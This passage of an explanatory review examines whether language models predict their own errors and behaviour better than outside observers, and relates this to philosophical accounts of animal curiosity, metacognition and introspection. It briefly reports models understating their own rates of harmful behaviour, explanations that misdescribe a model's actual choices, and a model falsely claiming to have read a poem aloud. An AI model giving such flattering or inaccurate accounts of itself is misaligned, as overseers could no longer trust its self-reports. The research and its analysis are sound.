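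A tie means little if all models behave alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know about each model. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, then the share of behaviour specific to the model is

$$1 - (r/c)^2$$

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is 0.56. Across the evaluations, the share ranged from about 0.04 to about 0.97. The highest values came from tasks in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. The models did not predict themselves well there either, although they saw only the opening of a long interaction.

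The lowest value came from the evaluation closest to error prediction, which measured how well models did in different subjects. The models had almost the same strong and weak subjects, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. It could add more on single questions, since models disagree on about one in five.

The models did give more flattering answers about themselves on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. They put their own rate 0.15 lower on average than the rate for AI agents in general, or 0.09 lower when they could see the exact questions. Their answers about AI agents in general had much less of this bias and predicted their own behaviour at least as well.

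Blandfort and Pawar trained four models, each on a record of its own behaviour. The models became better only at predicting the behaviour they had trained on. Training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved earlier.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested predictions about single responses. Their program finds an odd response, edits the prompt and checks whether the oddity disappears. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in 1 of 30. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model, when trained on data about the other, predicted the other's behavior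 as well as the other predicted its own.

### Explanations that help others predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, obtained a positive result with a different design. A model makes a yes-or-no judgement about a described person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a similar person who differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The benefit is the share of its mistakes that the explanation removes:

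$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent removes 9 of every 30 mistakes, which is an NSG of 30 per cent. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family, using a model that had given the same answer about the same person.

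| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations helped the predictor more than another model's did in every family. Part of this advantage could come from the model seeing its written reasoning when it explained itself, but the Gemma models also had an advantage and do not write such reasoning. If the predictor starts with 30 mistakes in 100, a difference of three points in the share of mistakes removed is about one more correct prediction in 100. Most of the benefit came from information that another model's explanation also contained.

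Each outsider in this test had explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's, and was not trying to explain the target. The result shows that an explanation reflects the criteria of the model that wrote it, which is an achievement for a self-report. It doesn't show that the model has information about itself that an observer couldn't work out from a record of its judgements. The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. When it came first, the model could base its answer on the explanation.

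Explanations can also mislead. Between 6 and 15 per cent of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to guess wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 explained that it would let a car run into four men because it avoided intervening, but it chose to swerve when the men and women in the scenario were swapped.

### One answer or a general habit

The results on correctness are fairly consistent. Xiao et al. and Ashuach et al. both found ties across all questions. Only Ashuach et al. looked separately at disagreements, where an advantage of the size they found would be easiest to see. MMLU also mixes factual questions with reasoning problems, which would dilute an advantage limited to facts.

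For behaviour, the main difference may be between a single decision and a general tendency. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the activations that produce a model's response to one prompt can also inform a report about that response. How often the model behaves a certain way across many situations depends on the weights as a whole, and no single run of the network contains that rate. That would explain why explanations of one judgement carried some information about the model while predictions of its general rates did not. It also fits the advantage on factual questions, since a model may recall a fact while it reads the question.

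The finding by Karvonen and colleagues fits less well, because it concerned single responses and was still a tie. But those models had to predict the effect of a changed prompt that they had not processed. The experiments also differ in their models, training and observers, and none varied just one of these factors at a time. It probably also matters whether a researcher reads a model's activations or asks it questions. A probe can find information that a model never puts into words, so a negative result from questions does not rule out a positive one from probes.

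### How to read a tie

If an outside observer predicts a model's errors as well as the model itself does, a user has no special reason to rely on the model's self-prediction and can choose whichever predictor is most accurate. The 8-billion-parameter model that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight records predicted Llama3-70B's errors with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama3-70B's own untrained estimate.

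A model may still have an internal signal of its errors when an outside observer predicts them equally well. A friend who knows when you last ate might guess your hunger as accurately as you report it, but you would still feel hungry. Similarly, the unknown-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma helps cause refusals, even if another model's activations could predict those refusals equally well. Such a signal would not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, which is based on how reliable the two predictions are, not how they are produced.

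The observers in these experiments are also unusually well informed. They are networks of the same general kind as the target, trained on similar data, and most were given the target's graded answers. A network that predicts its own errors less accurately than such an observer may still predict them better than a less informed observer would. A linear probe or a short round of training may also fail to extract information that the network contains about its errors.

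Singh and colleagues point out that the advantage for self-prediction found by Binder and others is consistent with a model simulating its own response. Such a model begins to do the task and uses the outcome as its prediction, much as someone might find out whether they can spell a word by spelling it. No other model can run exactly that simulation, so the model has privileged access, but it doesn't need to represent its own states to run it.

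## Whether curiosity and error signals represent ignorance

A network can accurately predict its errors and act on those predictions without representing its own ignorance. A high predicted loss might represent the network's lack of knowledge, or it might represent only the difficulty of the input or the risk in the situation. Philosophers face the same choice of interpretations with animals, many of which behave as if they want to know things but show little sign of thinking about their own minds.

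### Curious bees

Animals often investigate things that bring them neither food nor safety. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) gives several examples. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food ignored an open supply of it until they had explored the fresh bedding in their cage. Octopuses handled plastic toys as often when full as when hungry, so they probably did not mistake the toys for food. Rhesus monkeys gave up some of their juice to learn the result of a gamble, although the information was useless to them, and they gave up more when the odds were closer to even. Even honeybees fly around the hive and learn the layout of the landscape before they start to forage.

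Philosophers and psychologists usually define curiosity as a desire to know. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, sees a problem with this definition. He argues that a creature must be able to identify some kinds of food in order to want food. Likewise, a creature that wants knowledge needs a concept of knowledge, and therefore some understanding of its own mind. Researchers disagree about whether even monkeys have that. So either bees are not curious, or they understand more about minds than anyone has shown, or the definition or the argument about concepts is flawed.

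In 2018 Carruthers argued that the problem lay in the definition of curiosity, which he took to be an attitude towards a question, such as where the hive is. That question doesn't refer to the bee's mind. Curiosity makes a lost bee fly in loops, which usually leads it to the hive. He compared this to fear, which makes an animal run away. Running away usually makes the animal safe, but the animal doesn't need to represent safety in order to run. Similarly, curiosity could produce knowledge without the animal representing knowledge.

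Carruthers argued that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing it, in reply to the objection that the bee must first notice that it does not know where the hive is. His later paper *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* explains this with a chimpanzee who hears one male threaten another. In her brain, a separate group of neurons represents each possible winner. The groups gain activity as evidence comes in, and they inhibit each other until one reaches a threshold. If the top-ranking male is threatening an adolescent, the group for "the top male will win" reaches the threshold quickly and she loses interest. If the second-ranking male is threatening the top-ranking one, neither group reaches it, and this failure makes her look up and watch, even though her brain has represented only the two males and their fight, not her own ignorance.

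A classifier that abstains whenever no class has a probability above 0.9 may well abstain because of its ignorance, but it has no separate output that represents ignorance.

### A signal for "not known"

Carruthers later decided that a failure of recognition was not enough to explain curiosity. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), which first appeared online in 2021, he added a signal with the content "not known". One of his reasons is that curiosity often begins almost at once, whereas the brain would have to wait for some time limit to pass if curiosity began only when recognition had failed. Another is that animals repeat the kinds of investigation that have satisfied their curiosity before, so something in the brain must register the satisfaction and produce a reward. He therefore also posits a signal with the content "learning is happening".

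His example is a cat that hears a new mechanical toy. The toy's size and movement partly activate the neurons for a mouse, a ball and a piece of paper on a string, and each group prepares its own movements, such as pouncing or patting. Another group prepares the cat to approach carefully and inspect the toy. This inspection group gains more activity the less the others gain. Suppose a group takes control when it reaches 10 units of activity. If the mouse and ball groups inhibit each other and stay at 4 and 3, the inspection group can reach 10 first, and the cat investigates. With a real mouse, the mouse group would reach 10 quickly and the cat would pounce.

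Carruthers supports the idea with research on how people decide whether a string of letters is a word. A model with a separate accumulator for "not a word", which gains activity when recognition fails, has reproduced their responses. This shows that people could have such a mechanism, but it is indirect evidence about cats and bees. The "can't answer" features that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku compete in a similar way, but they are active by default and familiar names suppress them.

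The signal doesn't always lead to curiosity, because the animal must also treat the missing knowledge as relevant. In one of Carruthers's examples, a woman who likes wildlife sees something move in a tree, fails to recognise it and goes closer. Someone without that interest might walk on.

By 2022 Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams were arguing that signals of this kind are "model-free metacognition". They are metacognitive because they represent a state of the creature's own cognition, and model-free because the creature needs no model of minds, however simple, to have them. Another candidate for model-free metacognition was a signal of how heavily a task draws on the brain's capacity for attention and control.

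A model-free signal is about ignorance without classifying it as ignorance. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, illustrate this with a person who sees a shadowy shape in a forest and thinks "That might be dangerous". The shape is a bear, so the thought is about a bear, even though the person hasn't recognised it as one.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* keeps the ignorance signal but drops the questions. A simple question is either answered or not, whereas a young rat's curiosity about a maze fades gradually as it learns the layout. Questions would also have to seem good or bad to an animal for it to weigh curiosity against hunger or fear, and it is unclear how they could. In the new theory, the ignorance signal directly triggers urges to look, sniff or approach. The brain predicts and evaluates the results of these movements, which makes approaching the unknown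 object seem attractive. As the animal learns, the signal weakens, and so do the urges.

This version is the closest to an exploring agent such as Haber's, which also scores possible actions without formulating any question. It also makes the signal's content more important because, without questions, the ignorance signal is the main thing that distinguishes curiosity from any other urge to approach an object.

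### From carrying information to having content

Smoke carries information about fire, because smoke is more likely when there is a fire, but it does not represent fire. Carruthers draws on accounts by the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Robert Rupert, in which a signal must also have a function to represent something. Roughly, a signal represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this explains why the system has kept the signal and why the signal's effects are useful.

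In the cat's case, the argument is that the signal from the further group of neurons represents "not known". The signal is stronger when the cat has not recognised an object, so it carries the information that the object is not known. It also makes the cat inspect the object, which is useful when the cat doesn't know what the object is, but would waste time on a familiar ball and let a mouse escape. Evolution and learning have therefore preserved the link between signal and inspection because the signal tracks ignorance. The signal also meets the requirement that a representation can be wrong, since a random burst of activity might set it off in front of a familiar ball.

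The argument has to rule out other descriptions of the same signal. "Complicated" and "fast-moving" are easy to rule out. If one cat has played with a toy for a week and another has never seen it, the toy is equally complicated for both, but only the second cat's signal should be strong. "New to me" is harder to rule out because it also distinguishes the two cats.

Nagel gives an example of ignorance without newness. You have promised not to open a sealed envelope on the hall table. After three days it looks the same and you recognise it easily, but your curiosity about its contents has grown. A signal driven by failure to recognise an object would be absent here. Carruthers could answer that the competing groups of neurons now represent the possible contents, but then the signal has to respond to unanswered questions about familiar things as well as to unfamiliar things.

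The reward in random network distillation would fail the envelope test because it shrinks as observations become familiar, even when the agent still has something to find out.

### Risk instead of uncertainty

Carruthers is much more sceptical about another kind of evidence. In a common experiment, a macaque judges, for instance, which of two lines is longer. A correct choice earns a reward, and a wrong one leads to a boring pause. The monkey can also press a symbol to skip straight to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often when the lines are harder to tell apart, and many researchers have concluded that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty.

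Carruthers and Williams think the monkeys only estimate risk. A monkey imagines choosing a line, expects that this will probably lead to a pause, and finds skipping more attractive. It is estimating what will happen in the world if it acts. They make the same argument about memory tests, in which monkeys skip more often after a longer delay. A monkey that has forgotten the image it needs will expect to fail. Its behavior depends on whether it has the memory, but doesn't require it to monitor its memory.

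Capuchin monkeys rarely used the skip symbol in the original task, where a guess succeeded half the time. When experimenters increased the number of options to six, so that guesses succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, capuchins began to skip difficult trials. This fits the idea that they respond to risk, but an animal that monitored its own uncertainty would also have more reason to skip when guessing rarely works.

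The other evidence comes from an experiment that Carruthers and Williams ran with Nicholson and others on adults with and without autism. The participants did a skipping task modelled on the one for monkeys and a task in which they stated their confidence. If both tasks draw on the same ability to monitor uncertainty, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other, but the correlation was nearly zero in both groups. The autistic adults skipped as well as the others but did worse on the confidence task, and only performance on that task was related to how well people understood other minds. Carruthers and Williams admit that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition, one of which governs skipping, though they see little reason to believe it.

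In the same paper, they wrote that animals' searches for information are sensitive to ignorance "but without representing ignorance". By 2022 they had changed their minds about curiosity but not about skipping.

Skipping helps whenever failure is likely, whether the animal lacks knowledge or the outcome is random, but investigating helps only when there is something to find out. A signal for risk can therefore explain why skipping succeeds, while successful investigation requires a signal that tracks ignorance, at least roughly. Like the monkey, an abstaining classifier can learn that answering certain inputs leads to penalties without having any signal for what it doesn't know.

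### An appetite for surprise

Nagel agrees that many animals are curious, but she defends the traditional view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge. One of her objections to Carruthers is that his mechanism stops when the competition between groups of neurons ends, and a false belief can end it as well as knowledge can. If the cat wrongly concludes that the toy is a mouse, it stops hesitating. Carruthers sometimes describes the goal of curiosity as knowledge and sometimes as belief. Nagel thinks curiosity would be much less useful if it aimed only at belief, because an animal gains little from becoming decisive if it is no more likely to be right.

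She also points out that curious animals seek out the unfamiliar. Rats will cross an electrified floor to explore a new area, although they have not yet met anything there that they could fail to recognise. And she doubts that curiosity depends on relevance to a person's lasting interests. In one experiment, people waiting in a room could click pens with coloured stickers. Green pens were harmless, red ones gave a mild electric shock, and yellow ones might do either. In four minutes people clicked an average of 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green ones and 1.0 red ones, though they probably had no deep interest in pens.

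On Nagel's own account, animals learn when events violate their expectations, so an animal that finds surprise rewarding will be drawn to situations in which it learns. Reinforcement learning explains how it can seek out such situations, because the value of a surprise spreads back to the actions that led to it, just as the value of food does. The prospect of surprise can then draw a rat across the floor before anything surprising has happened. Nagel also uses the example of Haber's agents, which seek surprise more deliberately. Each has a self-model that predicts where its world model will fail, so it can choose those situations.

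Nagel compares curiosity to thirst to explain how it can aim at knowledge even if surprise is the reward. Neurons in the forebrain detect changes in ion concentration, which is a proxy for the balance of fluids in the whole body. The function of thirst is to maintain that balance. Surprise is likewise a proxy for a gain in knowledge, and it can occasionally mislead, as when an illusion surprises someone into a false belief.

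Nagel uses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, to explain why the target is knowledge and not just belief. Early in training, a bad move may happen to win, and the program will overrate it. After millions of varied games, the program will have corrected that mistake, and the moves it still rates highly keep their rating because they are good. Nagel calls the resulting state knowledge because its truth explains why the program still has it.

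AlphaZero has no curiosity reward, so an agent can gain knowledge without curiosity. Nagel argues that curiosity speeds up learning where other rewards are rare. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plays chess better than any human but scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge after a million rounds of training.

Her account distinguishes what a signal detects from its function. A prediction-error signal could detect only surprise and still function to help an animal gain knowledge, without having the content "not known". Animals could then be curious without representing ignorance.

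The weak point is randomness. Nagel says that static on a television is unsurprising because viewers have no particular expectations about it. But the prediction error that artificial agents use as a reward stays large on static, even when it is exactly the size the predictor should expect, so it does not measure surprise in this sense. Nagel accepts that curious agents can get stuck producing random events, and that people sometimes do too. She suggests that other animals mostly avoid this because they have few ways to generate random events. If so, rewarding error promotes knowledge only in environments where errors usually lead to learning. That may be true of a rat's surroundings, but it is not guaranteed in an environment built by a programmer.

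### Wanting to know without a concept of knowledge

Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, also defends the view that curiosity is a desire to know, but by attacking the argument about concepts. Haziza first defines curiosity more precisely, as a desire to come to know something for its own sake, which other desires may outweigh. Needing to find out whether a pharmacy is open does not count, because the knowledge is only a means to getting medicine. Someone who knows that learning the contents of a box would be fatal can still be curious about them, even though the desire to live outweighs the desire to know.

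Some of the support comes from language. It sounds contradictory to say that you are curious about why dogs bark but don't want to find out. This is good evidence about what people mean by "curious", but weaker evidence about the state that motivates a bee, because Carruthers thinks everyday descriptions of curiosity misrepresent it.

The argument about animals is stronger. Everyone in the debate agrees that a curious cat can in some way detect that it lacks knowledge, acts to get it, and stops once it has succeeded. Haziza proposes that an agent can have mental states with a given content, even without the corresponding concepts, if it can consistently detect whether that content is true and acts in ways that reliably make it true when it is not. By this principle, a cat can want to know what a toy is if it can consistently detect whether it knows this and, when it doesn't, acts in ways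 that reliably lead it to find out.

The principle is easy to satisfy. A thermostat meets it by detecting whether a room has reached 20 degrees and heating the room until it has. Anyone who doesn't want to attribute desires to thermostats has to say what else an agent needs to have them. The principle is still useful for artificial systems because researchers can test whether a system meets it. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error doesn't meet it when facing static, because nothing the agent does there produces knowledge.

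Haziza and Carruthers also disagree less now that Carruthers accepts a signal for ignorance that requires no concept of knowledge. But Haziza thinks this signal produces a desire to know, while Carruthers thinks it produces an attractive urge to investigate.

### Feelings about how thinking is going

Proust (2019) offers a further option in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*. She distinguishes metacognition that uses concepts of mental states from "procedural" metacognition, in which a creature monitors and controls its own cognitive activity without them. The monitoring relies on cues about how the processing is going, such as how long an answer takes to arrive or how many alternatives a question brings up. The brain learns from experience which cues predict success, and the cues produce feelings that a person might express as "this is difficult" or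 "this looks correct".

Proust thinks experiments on rats count against explanations based on reward. In one, by Kepecs and Mainen, rats smelled a mixture of two odours and had to indicate which was stronger. The reward came several seconds later, and in the meantime a rat could give up and start a new trial. Even when the mixture was the same, the rats' willingness to wait differed between correct choices and errors. The activity of about 20 per cent of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether the choice was right.

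This design keeps the stimulus constant, so a signal that differs between right and wrong responses to the same mixture can't reflect only how hard the mixture is. Comparing two attempts by a language model at the same question has the same advantage. The result in rats rules out a fixed association between each smell and a reward, but it may not rule out an estimate of risk that the rat makes afresh on each trial. A rat's sense of smell is noisy, so the same mixture may seem clear on one trial and ambiguous on the next, and the rat could judge its chances from how the mixture smelled that time.

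Goupil and Proust (2023), in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, extend the approach to curiosity. They propose that signals of a creature's own need for information produce a distinctive feeling, which then drives exploration. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts such signals but holds that the feeling is needed only to explain what people say about their curiosity. It also doubts that the feeling is as widespread among animals as curiosity is. The two theories therefore disagree much more about feelings than about what the signals represent. A researcher can ask what a network's error signal represents without first deciding whether the network feels anything.

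### What a predicted loss of 0.28 would have to mean

The classifier that outputs 0.8 for everyone in two groups provides a test case. In group B, "yes" is the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, so the expected squared error is 0.28, and an auxiliary head can learn to output that number. The error has two parts:

$$0.28 = \underbrace{0.6 \times 0.4}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(0.8-0.6)^2}_{\text{ignorance}} = 0.24 + 0.04$$

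In group A, where "yes" is always right, the error is 0.04 and all of it is ignorance.

| Group | Predicted loss now | Noise | Ignorance | Predicted loss after the classifier learns the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

By this measure the classifier is equally ignorant about both groups, yet the predicted loss is seven times as high for B, at 0.28. That loss falls only to 0.24 once the classifier has learned everything it can about B from its inputs. The predicted loss for B is therefore a much better indication of how hard B is to classify than of how much the classifier has yet to learn about it.

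The head's training supports that reading. Gradient descent adjusts the head until its output matches the total loss, so total loss explains the head's weights. The output would mean "not known" only if training compared it with a quantity that disappears when there is nothing left to learn. The excess loss in DEUP, the system of Lahlou and colleagues, is such a quantity. A head trained on it would output 0.04 for both groups, and that output would then fall to zero.

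To represent "I do not know this", the signal must also be about the particular network it belongs to. It has to come from that network's errors and change as the network learns. If the head had been trained on the average excess loss of ten different classifiers, its output would describe what classifiers of that sort tend not to know. The signal can be about one network without that network having a concept of itself, just as a fuel gauge is about the car it is connected to even though nothing on the dial identifies the car.

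Engineers could check this by training the classifier on group B, letting the head update on the new losses, and then presenting the same inputs again. The signal should fall if it represents the network's own ignorance, and stay the same if it represents how hard the inputs are for classifiers in general. They could run a similar check on Haber's self-model. Its threshold was also 0.28, and a forecast above it nearly always meant that an object was within reach, so the forecast could be read as "object nearby". That reading would be wrong if the forecast dropped after the world model mastered the objects, with an object still in view.

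A head that stopped training would keep its old output after the classifier had improved. Under theories that base content on a signal's history, that output would probably misrepresent the classifier's present loss. Nagel describes an alternative by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, in which a representation's content depends on what it would come to indicate as the system corrects it. A frozen head will not be corrected, so it is unclear what content it would have under this theory. Under either approach, a head that keeps training on total loss represents total loss.

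How the system uses the signal also matters. Suppose a program refuses to answer whenever the predicted loss exceeds 0.2. It will refuse everyone in group B, which will prevent many mistakes. The refusals are useful because the answers would often be wrong, whatever the reason, so interpreting the signal as "risky" fully explains their success. The macaque's skip symbol is useful for the same reason.

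If the program instead uses the signal to decide which examples to study, it benefits only when the errors are reducible. A program guided by total loss would choose group B over group A, although it has as much to gain from either, and would keep choosing B after it had nothing left to learn. A program guided by excess loss would give the groups equal priority and have no reason to study either once it had learned the true rates. An output of 0.04 from this second program could more reasonably be read as "I do not know this" than an output of 0.28 from the original one.

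Not knowing something is also different from being able to learn it. When a pattern is too complicated for a network, the network's excess loss stays high but its learning progress stops. These two measures correspond to the two signals that Carruthers attributed to his cat, "not known" and "learning is happening". An agent with only the first signal could represent its ignorance correctly and still have no sign that further study was useless.

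## Whether error prediction is self-monitoring or introspection

Cognitive scientists in Brussels built small neural networks to study what a system needs to know that it knows something. An ordinary network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence may learn the rules behind the sequence, but it can use them only to make predictions, and no part of it represents the fact that it has learned them. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) suggested adding a second network that takes the first one's activity as input and estimates whether the first is right.

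### Networks that bet on their own answers

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, compared such networks with people who had placed a high or low bet after each decision they made. People who can tell when they are right should bet high on correct decisions and low on mistakes. If they decide well but bet badly, they may be relying on knowledge they are not aware of having. One participant, known as GY, has blindsight, which means that in part of his visual field he can locate objects much more often than by chance, even when he is not aware of seeing them.

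In the simulation, a task network learns to reproduce its input. Comparator units subtract each output from the matching input. If the input is (1, 0, 0) and the output is (0.6, 0.1, 0), the comparators contain (0.4, −0.1, 0). A betting network computes weighted sums of these differences and activates one of two outputs, "high" or "low". Its training rewards high bets on correct answers and low bets on mistakes.

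The comparators measure an error that an auxiliary head would have to predict. They can measure it because the input is also the correct output, whereas a classifier's input does not include the correct label. The measurement is imperfect because the comparators treat the input as correct even when it contains noise.

In the blindsight simulation, 15 networks learned to recognise the position of a stimulus and to bet on their answers at the same time. The researchers then tested them on the same patterns, with or without extra noise. The noisy patterns represented stimuli too faint for GY to be aware of.

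The other main experiment used an artificial grammar. People saw letter strings such as TSXVPP, which followed hidden rules, and later judged which new strings followed the same rules. They did better than chance but bet poorly on their answers until the experimenters explained the rules. In the simulation, the betting network first trained on random patterns, only half of which the task network had learned. The researchers then froze the betting network, reset the task network and trained it on the strings for a short or long period. The betting network therefore had to judge answers about material it had never trained on.

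In the table, a good bet is a high bet on a correct answer or a low bet on a mistake. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns are calculated from the published totals.

| Who bet | Correct answers | Good bets | High bets after correct answers | High bets after mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74 | 32 | 16 | 23 |
| Networks, noisy stimuli | 78.5 | 48.5 | 37 | 9 |
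| GY, clear stimuli | 90 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Networks, clear stimuli | 80 | 66 | 63 | 23 |
| People, rules not explained | 80.5 | 49 | 45 | 33 |
| Networks, short training | 72 | 56 | 51 | 30 |
| People, rules explained | 73 | 73 | 73 | 27 |
| Networks, long training | 98 | 65 | 65 | 25 |

With noisy stimuli, Pasquali and colleagues' networks bet high four times as often after correct answers as after mistakes, so their bets contained information about their errors. Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the networks bet at chance level, because only 48.5 per cent of their bets were good, but the networks scored badly because they bet low too often. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the model in *Higher order thoughts in action* and likewise found that noise left its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones largely intact but made it much less likely to bet high.

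GY's bets on faint stimuli followed a different pattern. He bet high slightly more often after mistakes, so the simulation reproduces his poor betting but not the reason for it. Timmermans and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and cite later work suggesting that patients retain some ability to judge their own accuracy, which appears when they can give graded ratings instead of choosing between two bets.

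The networks with long training had a similar problem. They were right 98 per cent of the time, so always betting high would have made 98 per cent of their bets good, but only 65 per cent were. Training on random patterns gave the betting network some ability to rank answers about new material, but its threshold for betting high was badly wrong for that material. Kadavath's "I know" head had the same weakness when it was trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic.

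### One signal or two

Signal detection theory explains betting without a second network. Suppose that the evidence x for a stimulus averages 1 when the stimulus is present and −1 when it is absent, with random variation of standard deviation 1. If both cases are equally common, the best rule is to answer "present" when x is above zero. The chance that this answer is right depends only on how far x is from zero:

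$$P(\text{right}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|x|}}$$

The probability that the decision is correct is 0.60 for x = 0.2 and 0.95 for x = 1.5. A person could therefore bet high whenever x is more than 1 away from zero, using one signal for both the decision and the bet. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* trained a single artificial network to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with a smaller but certain reward available on some trials. The network chose the certain reward more often when the motion was weak or brief, as monkeys do. Sensible betting is therefore not evidence of a separate monitoring system.

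However, the formula never gives a value below 0.5, so a system that relies on it can rate an answer as uncertain but never as probably wrong. People often do notice their own mistakes. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* compares three kinds of model and finds that the one-signal kind cannot explain this, but the other two can. One keeps gathering evidence after the decision. The other, a second-order model, infers from separate evidence how well its own decision process did. Only the second-order model also explains why making a choice can change a person's confidence.

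Timmermans and colleagues add an experiment in which people sorted strings at chance level but still judged better than chance which of their answers were right. If both tasks relied on a single signal, people who sorted at chance should also have judged their answers at chance. In the betting networks, by contrast, the task network's answer depends on which output is most active, while the betting network receives the whole pattern of errors and can use details that don't affect the answer. But Timmermans and colleagues also cite modelling work in which strictly hierarchical models, whose second stage receives only what the first has processed, fitted human data better than models with two separate channels.

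The same distinction applies to classifiers. The self-entropy estimate uses one signal, because the probability that determines the answer also determines the expected loss. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, this estimate cannot exceed 0.25, but an auxiliary head can predict a higher loss. If a classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.04 when "yes" is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. If the head predicts a loss of 0.40, that implies "yes" has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, because 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.40.

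Pasquali and colleagues might still deny that a loss head gives a network knowledge of its own accuracy. In their third simulation, based on a card game, the betting network took the task network's hidden activations as input, as most loss heads do. They argue that because the same activations produce both the choice and the bet in this design, the knowledge remains "in" the system without being available "for" the system. This standard seems too strict for a loss head. Its input overlaps with the main head's, but it is trained to predict the main head's error, and its output can contradict the main head's confidence.

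### First-order and higher-order representations

*How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) defines a first-order representation as one about the world, such as "there is a cat on the left". A higher-order representation is about a first-order one. It might represent how strong the signal for the cat is, whether the cat is seen or imagined, or how unreliable the perception is. Only the last of these concerns noise or uncertainty. Complicated thinking, such as planning, can be entirely about the world, so it isn't necessarily higher-order.

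Peters and Azimi Asrari suggest that the brain combines two kinds of information about its uncertainty, following Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{uncertainty}\mid \text{estimate}) \propto P(\text{estimate}\mid \text{uncertainty})\;P(\text{uncertainty})$$

Confidence in a perception depends partly on a momentary, fallible reading of how noisy it is, and partly on what the brain has learned to expect in such conditions. Suppose 70 per cent of perceptions at the edge of vision are unreliable, and the momentary reading is "noisy" for 80 per cent of unreliable perceptions and 30 per cent of reliable ones. After a "noisy" reading, the chance that the perception is unreliable is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.09), or 86 per cent. In the centre of vision, where perhaps only 20 per cent of perceptions are unreliable, the chance after the same reading is 40 per cent. A person with wrong expectations about the edge of vision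 would have the wrong amount of confidence there, even if their momentary readings were perfect. Peters and a colleague found that errors of this kind could explain some gaps between people's confidence and their accuracy.

Artificial systems have rough equivalents. Disagreement among several networks is a momentary reading for one input. Oudeyer's robots recorded the average past error in each region, which is an expectation. An error predictor that receives both kinds of information, like the one in DEUP, can learn to combine them.

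A signal can vary with noise without representing it. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* reports that people's ratings of their control over an event changed when the sensory information was noisier. A first-order model could explain this as well as a second-order one, because noise also changes what people perceive. The researchers therefore tested the detailed distribution of the ratings and concluded that the ratings did not involve metacognition. Tests of memory face a similar problem. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* presents an evolved neural network that can memorise a pattern and decline a later test on it, but critics of such tests point out that a subject could do well by declining whenever a pattern looked complicated, without assessing its own memory.

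A prediction of loss is higher-order in the sense that it is meant to be about the network's own output. But a trained head may represent only the difficulty of the input. The checks in the previous section test for this, for example by measuring whether the head's output falls as the network learns.

### Standards for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that an introspective report be accurate and be caused by the internal state it describes. In one of their two cases involving Google's Gemini models, a model wrote a poem about elephants and described how it had done so, claiming to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. They conclude that the model was imitating human writers rather than introspecting.

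The second case was the temperature report that Song and colleagues later tested. At a low temperature, the model correctly described its temperature as low. Asked the same question at a high temperature, it denied having such a setting. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct reports as minimal introspection, although the model's evidence was its own text. They point out that many philosophers think people also learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

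Jack Lindsey of Anthropic keeps both requirements and adds two more in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. One is that the state must cause the report through a path inside the model. A report does not demonstrate introspection if someone could infer the state from the model's earlier text, so the temperature case does not qualify.

The other requirement is that the model represent the state itself before reporting it. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates the part of it that produces the word "love". The model may answer "I am thinking about love" only because it began a normal sentence and was then pushed towards that word. In that case, it did not first represent that it had a thought about love.

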